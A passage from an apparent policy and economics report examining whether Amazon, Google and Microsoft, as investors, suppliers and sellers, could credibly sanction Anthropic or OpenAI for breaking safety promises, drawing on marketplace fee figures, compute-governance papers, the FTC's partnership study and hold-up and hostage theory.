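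Amazon's Anthropic shares and notes were thus together worth about $310 billion on paper, nearly three times the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. If a public break with Amazon cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $31 billion on paper, almost as much as three years of Anthropic's minimum payments.

### Selling Claude through the clouds

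A customer that buys Claude through a cloud marketplace contracts with Anthropic, which pays the cloud company a fee. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use or build it into their products.

The marketplaces brought in 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025 (about $2.16 billion of nearly $4.6 billion), according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which drew on Reuters' report of a confidential draft of the prospectus. The share reached 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

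The marketplaces' share has fallen since. It was 44 percent over the first nine months of 2026, which implies a share of only about 40 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic's total revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, which shows that it can grow quickly through its own sales, though one quarter is limited evidence.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in marketplace fees in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. The fee may have risen steeply since. Lichtenberg cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these sellers rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If Bloomberg was comparing with the first half of 2025, the increase alone equals about 34 cents per dollar of marketplace sales.

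The fee formula may be the reason. According to *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026), when Amazon sells Claude, it takes half of the gross profit that remains after cloud costs. Under this formula, the fee rises as the model becomes cheaper to run. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The same calculation for a year earlier gives nearly 90 cents. Amazon's half of the remainder would therefore have risen from about 6 cents to about 42 cents per dollar of revenue. These are averages over all of Anthropic's sales, and the formula comes from a second-hand report, so the calculation shows only that a large rise in the fee is plausible.

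Anthropic counts a marketplace customer's whole payment as revenue and records the marketplace's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI told investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic answered that accounting rules call for it because Anthropic sets the price and provides the service. The choice of method affects any comparison of the two companies' sales.

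The marketplaces give the cloud companies two other advantages. First, the cloud companies handle customers' payments. At the end of 2025, they were due to collect 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, and a dispute could delay that cash even though the customers' contracts are with Anthropic. Second, they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which is useful because they sell competing models to the same customers.

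### One dollar of Claude sales through Amazon

In the prospectus, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". For example, suppose a bank buys one dollar's worth of Claude through Amazon's Bedrock marketplace.

When a customer spends a dollar on Anthropic's models through Amazon, Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The fee averaged 16 cents in 2025 and may now be twice that. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, including the cost of developing new models. Part of this goes back to Amazon for the use of its machines, and the rest goes to Google, SpaceX and other suppliers.

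Amazon also owns about a seventh of Anthropic and has a claim on that fraction of any profit left. Anthropic had no operating profit in the third quarter, so for now Amazon benefits as a shareholder mainly because sales like this one raise the price investors will pay for Anthropic's shares.

If the bank had chosen one of Amazon's own Nova models, Amazon would have paid Anthropic nothing and kept the whole dollar, less the cost of running the model. As a rival, Amazon therefore has some reason to steer customers away from Claude, but it also has reasons to help Claude sell, because it supplies Anthropic, sells Claude and owns a stake in the company.

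If Amazon removed Claude from Bedrock after a safety breach, the effect on Amazon's income would depend on what its customers did next. A bank that used Claude through Bedrock might switch to Amazon's own model, Nova, and Amazon could earn more than before. If the bank bought Claude directly from Anthropic, Amazon would lose its fee on the sale but might still receive rent for the machines that run Claude. The worst result for Amazon would be for the bank to move to Google's or Microsoft's cloud to keep using Claude, because it might take its data and other software with it.

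The two companies have already had friction over the marketplace. Anthropic was unhappy that Amazon's engineers took too long to add new Claude features to Bedrock, according to 張, while Amazon's engineers were frustrated that they could not customise the models in depth. No one has suggested that Amazon was slow on purpose. But a deliberate delay would affect customers in the same way, and a seller could easily use one as a mild, partial sanction. Since the spring of 2026, Amazon's customers have been able to use Anthropic's own platform through their Amazon accounts, which gives Anthropic a partial remedy.

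### Several partners instead of one

Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, whereas OpenAI began with Microsoft as its only partner. In a May 2026 funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", but by then it was selling Claude on all three of the largest clouds.

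Amazon's fee applies only to sales it handles, so Anthropic can avoid it by selling directly, but OpenAI cannot avoid Microsoft's revenue share that way. No report of Anthropic's contracts describes Amazon or Google as having a right comparable to Microsoft's long licence to OpenAI's models. If Anthropic could withdraw Claude and did so, Amazon and Google would have to use their own models or another developer's.

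If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic, Anthropic could move some work to Google's, Microsoft's or SpaceX's machines. Anthropic told investors that it manages Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD as a single pool. It could therefore move work more easily than a company whose software runs on only one kind of chip.

However, the other suppliers may not have spare capacity. *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on a leaked draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly regard it as a competitor. Anthropic also warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of other developers they have invested in. It now leases equipment itself and works with smaller data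 centre operators, though it worries that their short track records make them less reliable. Four large suppliers protect Anthropic fairly well against losing a small part of its capacity, but with chips this scarce it could not quickly replace everything it gets from Amazon or Google.

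## The view that partners can discipline a developer

The case that a partner's threat could work starts from the fact that the partner controls the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that companies renting out computing power should help to enforce safety rules on AI developers. They compared them with banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and sometimes refuse a payment. They proposed four roles for a cloud company:

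- Securing systems: it protects the developer's models and methods from theft, as it already does in part by guarding its buildings and running firewalls.
- Keeping records: it stores information on who used which chips and for how long.
- Verifying: it checks who its customers are and whether they are using the machines as they declared.
- Enforcing: it limits or ends service to a customer that breaks the rules.

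### Detecting a breach and cutting off service

Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a cloud company would only have to watch those customers. It would ask each one to declare its work and compare the answer with data from the cloud company's own machines. The chips training a large model run at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Cloud companies already record chip hours for billing, and many record power use and network traffic for maintenance, so they can tell roughly what kind of work a customer is doing, and how much, without reading its code or data.

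Heim and colleagues cited research in which software used such data to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted it would be as accurate in commercial data centres, where hardware and software vary more. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

If the data contradicted the declaration, the cloud company could ask for an explanation, slow the work down, stop one job or close the account. Closing an account was "highly feasible" in 2024, since cloud companies control the hardware and already close customers' accounts. Blocking one model on rented machines was not possible without seeing the customer's code or data. Blocking a model is much simpler in a marketplace, where the cloud company can take it off sale.

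*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several authors from OpenAI, argues that computing power is easier to control than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect the person using it, but nobody can take back a published algorithm, which is very easy to copy. Large AI data centres are also hard to hide, their capacity is easy to measure, and only a few companies make the best chips or rent them out in large numbers.

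A partner could therefore quickly stop a developer's work on its machines, and the developer would have few other places to go. This control weakens over time because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues expected control over the most capable models to last longer, as long as more computing power kept improving them.

### Whether the argument needs a government

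Both papers mainly propose duties that governments would impose. A regulator would write the rules, and the cloud company would check that developers followed them and act if they did not. Sastry and colleagues thought cloud companies should not decide for themselves who gets computing power, because the companies have a "profit incentive to overgrant access".

In 2023, the United States took a step towards such duties with an executive order that told the government to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The order did not require the companies to cut off an American developer, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

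A cloud company can cut off a customer without a law requiring it to. Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own large contracts, so a partner would probably have to negotiate such conditions into those contracts.

Without a law, a developer that loses one supplier can move to another that has room. A law would bind all suppliers. It would also penalise a cloud company that ignored a breach, which matters because the partners profit from the developers' success. Heim and colleagues named Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as cases with "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommended extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly limits on such partnerships.

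The technical half of their argument therefore holds without a government, but it gives a partner no reason to act. Anyone who thinks partners would discipline a developer voluntarily has to find that reason in the partners' commercial interests.

### What a partner has to protect

The partners sell many products besides OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Almost nine-tenths of Microsoft's revenue in the September 2026 quarter came from sources other than OpenAI, much of it from businesses that trust Microsoft with their documents and email. Microsoft presents all the models in Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, as running inside its own secure environment (rquickenden, 2026, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*). If one of those models leaked a customer's files, the customer would complain to Microsoft first, even if another company had trained the model.

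Legal liability might also push a partner to act, though it is hard to predict how a court would divide the blame between the developer that trained a model and the partner that sold it. A partner that knew of a safety breach and kept selling the model would probably be in a worse position than one that did not know. Heim and colleagues noted that a cloud company's records could help investigators assign responsibility after an accident. The same records might show what the cloud company knew. The risk of liability therefore gives a partner a reason to act on any breach it discovers, but it also discourages the partner from looking for breaches.

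These motives are strongest when a breach endangers the partner's own customers. If a developer released a model that outsiders could easily trick into revealing private data, Microsoft or Amazon could lose business within weeks. If the developer skipped a promised test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, the danger would fall on the public, and a partner might lose no business unless the lapse became a scandal.

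### Microsoft's alternatives to OpenAI

A partner can more easily threaten to stop using a developer's models if it has replacements. Microsoft once relied on OpenAI for Copilot but has since added models from other developers and its own laboratory.

By September 2026, Copilot offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and chat. Users can pick a model from a menu or let Copilot choose one to suit the task. Copilot added newer models from both developers to the menu in October, according to Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026). buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) reported that the menu also included SpaceXAI's Grok by mid-November.

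Microsoft is also making Claude easier to use in Europe. It plans to turn Claude on by default for British Copilot users on December 9, according to Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026). Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) gives the same date and adds that the change will not apply where an administrator has disabled the models. Microsoft is also bringing Claude into the EU Data Boundary, its arrangement for processing European customers' data within Europe.

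Microsoft has started to replace some outside models in its products with its own, called MAI. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in July 2026 that MAI models were handling "tens of thousands of prompts" that had previously gone to outside models in Excel, Outlook and similar products. That was a small fraction of the total, since Copilot processes many millions of prompts a week. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the early results promising, and Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were the next products due to use MAI models, according to Developpez.com's *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic* (2026).

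Microsoft released seven more models on November 17. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), one of them, MAI Code 2, reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft built Decision-1.1, a small model for making routine choices inside software, on another company's model, Google's Gemma 4.

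Bloomberg's source said that Microsoft was replacing outside models to save money, and nothing suggests that safety played a part. But Microsoft could use the same system to sanction a developer. When Copilot chooses the model, Microsoft can send a developer fewer requests without removing that developer's models from the menu or announcing the change. It could do this gradually and reverse it later, which fits Schelling's advice to divide a painful threat into smaller ones.

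Having alternatives can also weaken Microsoft as an enforcer, because the fewer requests Copilot sends to OpenAI, the less OpenAI would lose if Microsoft stopped sending them. The alternatives would also help less if OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened the same safety rule. Microsoft could easily replace one with the other, but to punish both it would have to rely much more on its own models and Grok. Changing Copilot's default model also would not affect OpenAI's supply of computing power, which OpenAI can now buy from any cloud.

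### How one punishment could pay for itself

As Schelling argued, a party may carry out a punishment that hurts it now for the sake of its later dealings. The economic version of this argument draws on *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, in which Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises, buyers cannot check the product's quality until they have paid, and their only way to punish the seller is to stop buying.

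A seller that cheats makes a large profit once, because it charges the high-quality price for something cheap to produce. It then loses all its later profits from those buyers. An honest seller makes a smaller profit in every period. If *H* is the honest profit per period, *C* is the profit in the one period of cheating, and *r* is the interest rate per period, honesty pays when:

C / H < (1 + r) / r

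At an interest rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit. The result depends heavily on how much the seller cares about the future. If a developer valued a dollar next year at only 50 cents today, *r* would be 100 percent, and cheating would pay if it brought in more than twice the honest profit. A developer that expected the race for the best model to be decided within a year or two might discount the future this heavily.

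The formula also shows that a threat to leave doesn't deter a seller who makes no profit worth keeping. Under perfect competition, *H* is zero and sellers always cheat. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers have to pay more than the competitive price, so that the seller has something to lose. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the advantage it gets from a partner over its alternatives. That advantage is large while chips are scarce, as the high price of Anthropic's short-term computing showed. If chips became plentiful, a threat to withhold them would be much less effective.

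This kind of enforcement does not need a safety clause in the contract. Klein and Leffler cited earlier research by Stewart Macaulay, though they called the evidence sketchy. Macaulay found that businesses seldom used formal contracts or lawsuits to enforce promises and relied mostly on the threat of losing future business.

However, punishment is much easier in their model than it would be for a cloud company. Every buyer learns of the cheating by the next period and stops buying from the seller who cheated. Buyers lose nothing by leaving because there are many other sellers just like that one. Amazon could not replace Anthropic so easily, and Google and Microsoft might welcome the business that Amazon turned away.

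A partner would therefore have to weigh the cost of punishing a developer against the later benefit. Suppose, to use invented figures, that withholding new capacity for six months would cost the partner $2 billion, and that the partner wants a 10 percent annual return. The punishment would be worthwhile if better conduct afterwards were worth more than $200 million a year to the partner. The partner's other developers would hear about the punishment too, so it might improve their conduct as well.

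A partner deciding whether to punish a developer would count only the benefits to itself, such as fewer lawsuits and fewer lost customers. Most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to other people, so the partner might decline to impose a punishment that would do society much more good than harm.

### Whether a partner would notice a breach

A partner can only discipline a developer for a breach it knows about. A cloud company can observe much of what happens on its machines, but most promises in a safety framework concern tests and safeguards, which are much harder to observe from outside. The table applies Heim and colleagues' 2024 findings to four possible breaches.

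| Possible breach | What a cloud company could learn by running the machines |
|---|---|
| Training a larger model than the developer declared | Probably enough to suspect it, from the chips, hours, power and network traffic |
| Skipping a promised safety test | Nothing reliable without seeing the developer's code or data |
| Releasing a model before its safeguards are ready | That large-scale use has begun, but not whether the safeguards work |
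| Protecting a model poorly against theft | How good its own security is, but not how careful the developer is |

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data except in narrow circumstances, such as under a legal order, and few businesses would use them otherwise. Detection is even harder when a developer uses several clouds. Each of Anthropic's four large suppliers, for example, sees only its own part of the work. Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could share information about customers, but warned that this might raise competition-law problems.

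A partner has other ways to find out about a breach. Microsoft's licence covers the weights of OpenAI's models, so it could run its own safety tests, and any company that sells a model can at least try it out first. Such tests would show whether a model was dangerous but not whether the developer had kept its promises. Still, if Microsoft easily found a serious danger that OpenAI's published results did not mention, it would have good grounds to ask questions. Employees, journalists and regulators may also reveal a breach, but perhaps only months later, after the developer has profited from it. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a developer that can cheat for longer before anyone notices has more reason to try.

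A partner could avoid much of the problem by making the developer prove that it had kept its promises. Sastry and colleagues described a government rule under which a developer planning a large release would have to submit audit results before getting the computing power. A partner could ask for the same thing in a contract. The partner would then not need to discover a skipped test, because a missing report would be enough to hold up the release. This would also provide the precise, visible limit that Schelling thought a threat needed.

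The partner would still have to trust the audit. Some modern chips have a sealed area that can prove to an outsider that a particular program ran, without revealing the code or data. A developer might use this to show that it had run a safety test, although in 2024 nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use. People would still have to judge whether the test was a good one, because the method would show only that it had been run.

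A cloud company that demanded audits when its rivals did not would risk losing the developer's next order. It has the best chance of getting the developer to agree when chips are scarce and it has not yet signed a new contract, because the developer then needs capacity that the company is not yet obliged to provide.

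## The view that partners are too locked in to punish a developer

If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic after a safety breach, it would lose a large cloud customer, a popular product and part of the value of its own shares. Some people conclude that no partner would do this and that developers know it, so a partner's threat would not be credible in Schelling's sense.

### What the FTC found

Much of the public evidence on these partnerships comes from the FTC. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership contracts, along with information on why they signed them, the partner's influence over the developer, and any internal analysis of the effect on competition. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency do this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent material until September 2024,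 and agency staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. The staff hid many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "one" cloud company wrote something without learning which.

All three partnerships gave the cloud company a large financial interest in the developer. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Press reports also described revenue shares, and the staff partly confirmed these reports from internal documents. Some companies thought the cloud company might eventually buy the developer outright, while others were less enthusiastic about the idea.

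Partners' influence over developers' decisions varied. At least one contract let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson said regular meetings would continue and would strengthen collaboration on safety and security. Advice and advance notice would let a partner hear about a risky release and object to it, but would not give it the power to stop the release.

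Several contracts restricted what the developer could offer to other clouds. One effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model itself before putting it on the partner's cloud, and from keeping much better models for its direct customers. Developers also had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud, a practice the staff called "circular spending". One cloud company listed the large cloud order first among its reasons for the partnership.

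The cloud companies learned a great deal in return. One saw its developer's weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Another planned to train its own models on its developer's output. In at least one partnership, employees spent most of their time working in the other company's teams.

The staff also described the obstacles a developer would face in switching clouds. The contractual ones were spending commitments and exclusivity, and the technical one was the chips. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, and a developer that changes chips has to rewrite the software that works directly with them. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and a change to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later.

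Later contracts have overtaken several of these findings:

| What the FTC staff described | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI can use and sell through any cloud |
| One developer could not release a model before its partner's cloud had it | OpenAI still has to launch its products on Azure first, with an exception |
| Anthropic had promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google | At least $110.0 billion and $121.3 billion |
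| Microsoft had a capped claim on OpenAI's profits | Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes | Still true |
| Both developers got large-scale computing only from cloud companies | Anthropic also rents from SpaceX and leases equipment itself |

The developers are now much freer to leave than they were in 2024, but each side has far more money at stake if they do.

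### Two commissioners' objections

Two FTC commissioners voted to publish the study but dissented from its last main part, where staff discussed the partnerships' possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns and called the evidence "snapshots", though she thought it left no doubt that the three cloud companies play a significant role in shaping AI.

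They rejected the part that discusses switching costs. Their objection does not undermine the evidence from contract terms and internal documents, but it weakens the inference that the terms would keep a developer from leaving. The staff had suggested that the contracts could turn developers into long-term customers of their partners. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had won the right to sell through any cloud, but it had also ordered another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. The staff were therefore wrong about how much exclusivity would bind developers, but probably right about developers becoming long-term customers.

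Holyoak also noted that some of these companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI, and she wondered whether contracts between them might contain terms that restricted free speech in consumer products. Her concern was censorship, but a safety condition in a cloud contract would also be a private term governing how a model behaves. A partner that imposed one might therefore face political criticism as well as a commercial loss.

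### From competition to safety

The FTC staff examined whether the partnerships might harm competition, but a term that harms competition can also make a partner better able to enforce safety promises. When Azure was OpenAI's only cloud, rival clouds could not win OpenAI's business, and Microsoft could have halted nearly everything OpenAI did. The switching costs in the study also fall on the developer and, taken alone, make a partner's threat more frightening.

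To conclude from the study that a threat over safety is empty, one would also have to show that:

- the partner would lose heavily from a break, and not only the developer;
- the partner could not make up the loss by renting the machines to someone else or selling another model;
- the loss would be greater than anything the partner gained by acting, which depends on present-day figures;
- the same is true of partial sanctions, which cost the partner less;
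- the developer knows all this, since a developer that wrongly fears a cutoff may still behave.

The study has some evidence that partners depended on developers. One cloud company wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it risked missing the chance to develop the technology it needed. Executives at one company agreed that paying for their own models as well as a developer's made little sense. Microsoft's sales still suggest heavy dependence on OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives a higher share than Bloomberg's estimate of more than half.

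Other documents suggest that partners could manage without a particular developer. One cloud company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, which implies that it expected to need them less over time. Another cloud company saw little risk in the developer's spending commitment because it could resell the machines or use them itself. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. He said this just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, when Microsoft had strong reason to reassure its customers.

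The study therefore partly supports the first point, gives some evidence against the second and does not address the others. The rest of the case for lock-in has to come from economic theory.

### Investments that are worth less elsewhere

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains how two companies that chose each other freely can become stuck with each other. In its example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price works out to $4,000 a day. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in only $1,000 a day. A second publisher could use it where it stands, but would pay no more than $3,500 a day.

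Once the press is installed, the owner has already paid for it. It earns $4,000 a day, which is the $5,500 rent less $1,500 in running costs. That is $3,000 more than the $1,000 it could earn if the owner moved it, and economists call this excess a quasi-rent. The first publisher can try to take $2,000 of it by refusing to pay more than about $3,500 a day, perhaps saying that the newspaper business is bad. The owner's best alternative is the second publisher, who pays no more than that. This is the hold-up problem, and it can arise even if there were dozens of publishers and press owners to choose from at the start.

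The owner would lose the same $2,000 each day by leaving the first publisher for the second. If there were no second publisher, the owner would lose the whole $3,000. So the more closely an owner fits a machine to one customer, the more the owner loses by dropping that customer.

A cloud company is in the position of the press owner when it fills a data centre with chips and networks arranged for one developer. How much it would lose by dropping the developer depends on the chips. Many AI companies already have software for Nvidia's chips, so a cloud company could rent those to someone else fairly easily while they are scarce. Amazon would probably have more trouble finding new tenants for a very large block of its Trainium chips, because many tenants would have to rewrite their software first.

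A minimum spending commitment largely protects a cloud company from hold-up by the developer, but not if the cloud company itself cuts off supply. Anthropic, for example, does not have to pay for capacity that a supplier withholds.

However, Klein and colleagues also described a hold-up by the press owner, which counts against the view that a supplier's threats are empty. A newspaper that cannot print loses a great deal within days, so the owner could demand a higher rent by threatening to remove the press. Klein and colleagues considered this threat credible even if carrying it out would be illegal. They noted that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, which can usually wait to print, generally do not.

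AI developers are more like newspapers in this respect, because their customers send requests at every hour of the day. In the example, a one-day stoppage would cost the press owner $4,000, which is the rent less the running costs, and might cost the newspaper far more. A short interruption could likewise cost a cloud company little but badly hurt a developer. However, the press owner hopes to get a higher rent from the stoppage, while a cloud company that interrupted service over a skipped safety test would receive no such payment.

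Klein and his colleagues expected companies to respond to hold-up by merging, or by making less specialised investments and keeping standby facilities. The partners have not bought OpenAI or Anthropic, and Anthropic has instead kept several suppliers. That makes it easier for Anthropic to leave any one of them, and a partner that expects to lose a customer anyway has less to lose by punishing it.

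### Hostages

Companies can also use their exposure to each other to make a partnership more reliable. Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) developed this idea from his 1983 article "Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange". He uses "hostage" to mean anything valuable that a company would lose by backing out, such as a deposit or a factory that is useful only for that trade.

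Invented figures can illustrate his model. A supplier spends $10 on equipment that only one customer can use, and will later spend $20 making the product. The customer does not yet know what the product will be worth to it. Any value between $0 and $100 is equally likely, and the customer can cancel when it finds out.

If cancelling is free, the supplier has to charge about $35.50 to break even, because it must recover the cost of equipment left idle by cancelled orders. The customer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that. If the customer instead forfeits $10 to the supplier when it cancels, the supplier can break even at $30. The customer will then accept a product worth only $25, because paying $30 for it loses $5 and cancelling loses $10. The customer cancels only when the product is worth less than the $20 it costs to make.

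The hostage gives the customer a better price and makes it less willing to leave. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments work in much the same way, giving suppliers enough confidence to build.

#### Trade in both directions

Williamson then considered two companies that each buy from and sell to the other, and have each invested in specialised equipment to do so. If everything sells for $20 and costs $10 to make, a company that only buys will stop when the product is worth less than $20 to it. A company that also sells makes $10 on its own sales, and would lose that if its refusal to buy ended both trades, so it will keep buying until the product is worth less than $10 to it.

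Amazon and Anthropic also trade in both directions, though less symmetrically than in the model. Suppose a safety breach made some of Amazon's customers nervous and Claude less valuable to Amazon. If Amazon sold Claude but did not sell computing to Anthropic, a moderate fall in Claude's value might be enough for Amazon to drop it. If Amazon might also lose Anthropic's computing business by dropping Claude, the fall would have to be much larger. Trade in both directions raises the level of harm at which a partner would act, but a bad enough breach could still exceed that level.

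Companies may even seek out such ties. The economist Matthew Ellman described evidence that some deliberately choose technologies, ownership structures and contracts that would leave them less productive if they separated. Amazon may have decided to develop its chips with Anthropic partly to create such a tie, although it also wanted to make better chips.

#### Why hostages weaken a threat to leave

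Williamson distinguished commitments, which support a trade, from threats, which are made in a conflict, and observed that both usually depend on investments that cannot be undone. A cloud company that builds data centres for a developer and buys its shares convincingly shows that it will stay, which makes it hard to convince the developer that it is ready to leave.

A partner's threat to punish a developer is credible only if the partner would gain more than it would lose by carrying it out. A data centre built for one developer, or an office product built on that developer's model, adds to the potential loss but not much to the potential gain. Owning shares in the developer adds to both, because a large shareholder would benefit if punishment stopped the developer from taking a risk that could ruin it. But the shareholder would bear the fall in the share price at once, while the benefit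 would be uncertain and might come years later.

The same investments also increase what the developer would lose in a break, which partly offsets the weaker threat. Suppose a developer would lose $20 billion if its partner left and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that, an expected loss of $2 billion. If both then invested more, so that the developer would lose $40 billion but thought the chance was only 5 percent, the expected loss would still be $2 billion. Closer ties make the threat less effective only if they reduce the chance of a break by a larger factor than they increase the loss.

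Hostages have another drawback, which helps explain why a developer might refuse a strict safety clause. A company that holds a deposit may be tempted to provoke or invent a breach to keep the money. Williamson joked that a king who loves two daughters equally, and must give one as a hostage, should offer the ugly one, since her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Amazon's shares in Anthropic are a safer hostage in this respect, because Amazon would lose if a quarrel lowered their price and Anthropic would gain nothing. A clause that let Amazon leave its contract after a safety breach would be more dangerous. If the price of computing rose and made the contract unprofitable, Amazon might invent breaches, so Anthropic would have good reason to insist on an independent judge.

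### A lender that cannot afford to call in its loan

The argument about lock-in resembles a familiar problem in banking. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a property company, which then breaks a condition of the loan. The bank may demand immediate repayment, but the company would have to sell its building in a hurry for $60 million. If the bank waits, it sees a three in four chance of full repayment and a one in four chance of recovering only $50 million, which averages $87.5 million. Demanding repayment would therefore cost the bank $27.5 million on average. The company can do the same calculation, so it has little fear that the bank will enforce the condition.

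A partner with a large stake in a developer has a similar reason to overlook a safety breach, but the comparison with the bank fails in several ways. The bank has already lent its money and can recover it only from the borrower or by selling the building. A cloud company still owns its data centres and can rent them to someone else, as the company in the FTC study expected to do. Its shares in the developer are more like the loan, since their value depends on the developer's success.

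The bank also struggles to enforce the loan because doing so would ruin the borrower. Anthropic has several suppliers and a great deal of cash, so losing one partner would hurt it badly but might not destroy it. The partner could therefore punish Anthropic without losing its whole investment, though Anthropic would also have less to fear from the punishment.

A loan agreement normally sets conditions that both sides can check against the borrower's accounts, and gives the bank a right to act if the borrower breaks them. No announced term of the AI partnerships gives the cloud company a comparable right to act over safety. To punish a developer, it might therefore have to break its own contract, and the developer could then sue it.

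When a borrower breaches its loan terms, even a heavily exposed bank has milder options than demanding all its money back. It can charge a fee for overlooking the breach, raise the interest rate or ask for more security, and borrowers often agree because they need the bank's patience. A cloud company could likewise ask for an outside audit before it delivers extra capacity. But banks don't usually compete with their borrowers, and a cloud company might win some of the customers a developer lost through a sanction, which would give the developer reason to doubt that safety was the motive.

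## The view that partners would punish caution, not recklessness

A partner that earns more when models sell quickly has a reason to complain when a developer holds a model back for more testing. On this view, the cloud companies have power over OpenAI and Anthropic but would use it to hurry them.

Parts of this argument have been published, mostly about the AI industry in general. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) called the race among a few lightly regulated companies for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely agrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. Neither was writing about cloud partners in particular. Sastry and colleagues warned that cloud companies profit from giving out too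 much computing power, but a supplier can be lax about safety without punishing anyone for being careful. The rest of the argument is an inference from the contracts.

### How the contracts reward speed

A partner that sells a developer's models earns more when customers use them more. Amazon takes a fee on its sales of Claude, and Microsoft takes a share of OpenAI's revenue. If a better model would bring in more customers, holding it back costs the developer's partner money. Microsoft's loss may be mainly a delay in payment, because the total OpenAI owes it is capped. Microsoft would still receive the full amount if OpenAI reached the cap before the arrangement ends in 2030.

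The promised financing also rewards growth, since it depends partly on Anthropic's computing capacity and revenue and, as far as is known, not on safety. A developer that slowed down for a year might miss both kinds of target, but a delay of a few weeks would hardly matter, because Google's target covers twelve months of revenue and Anthropic has enough cash to wait.

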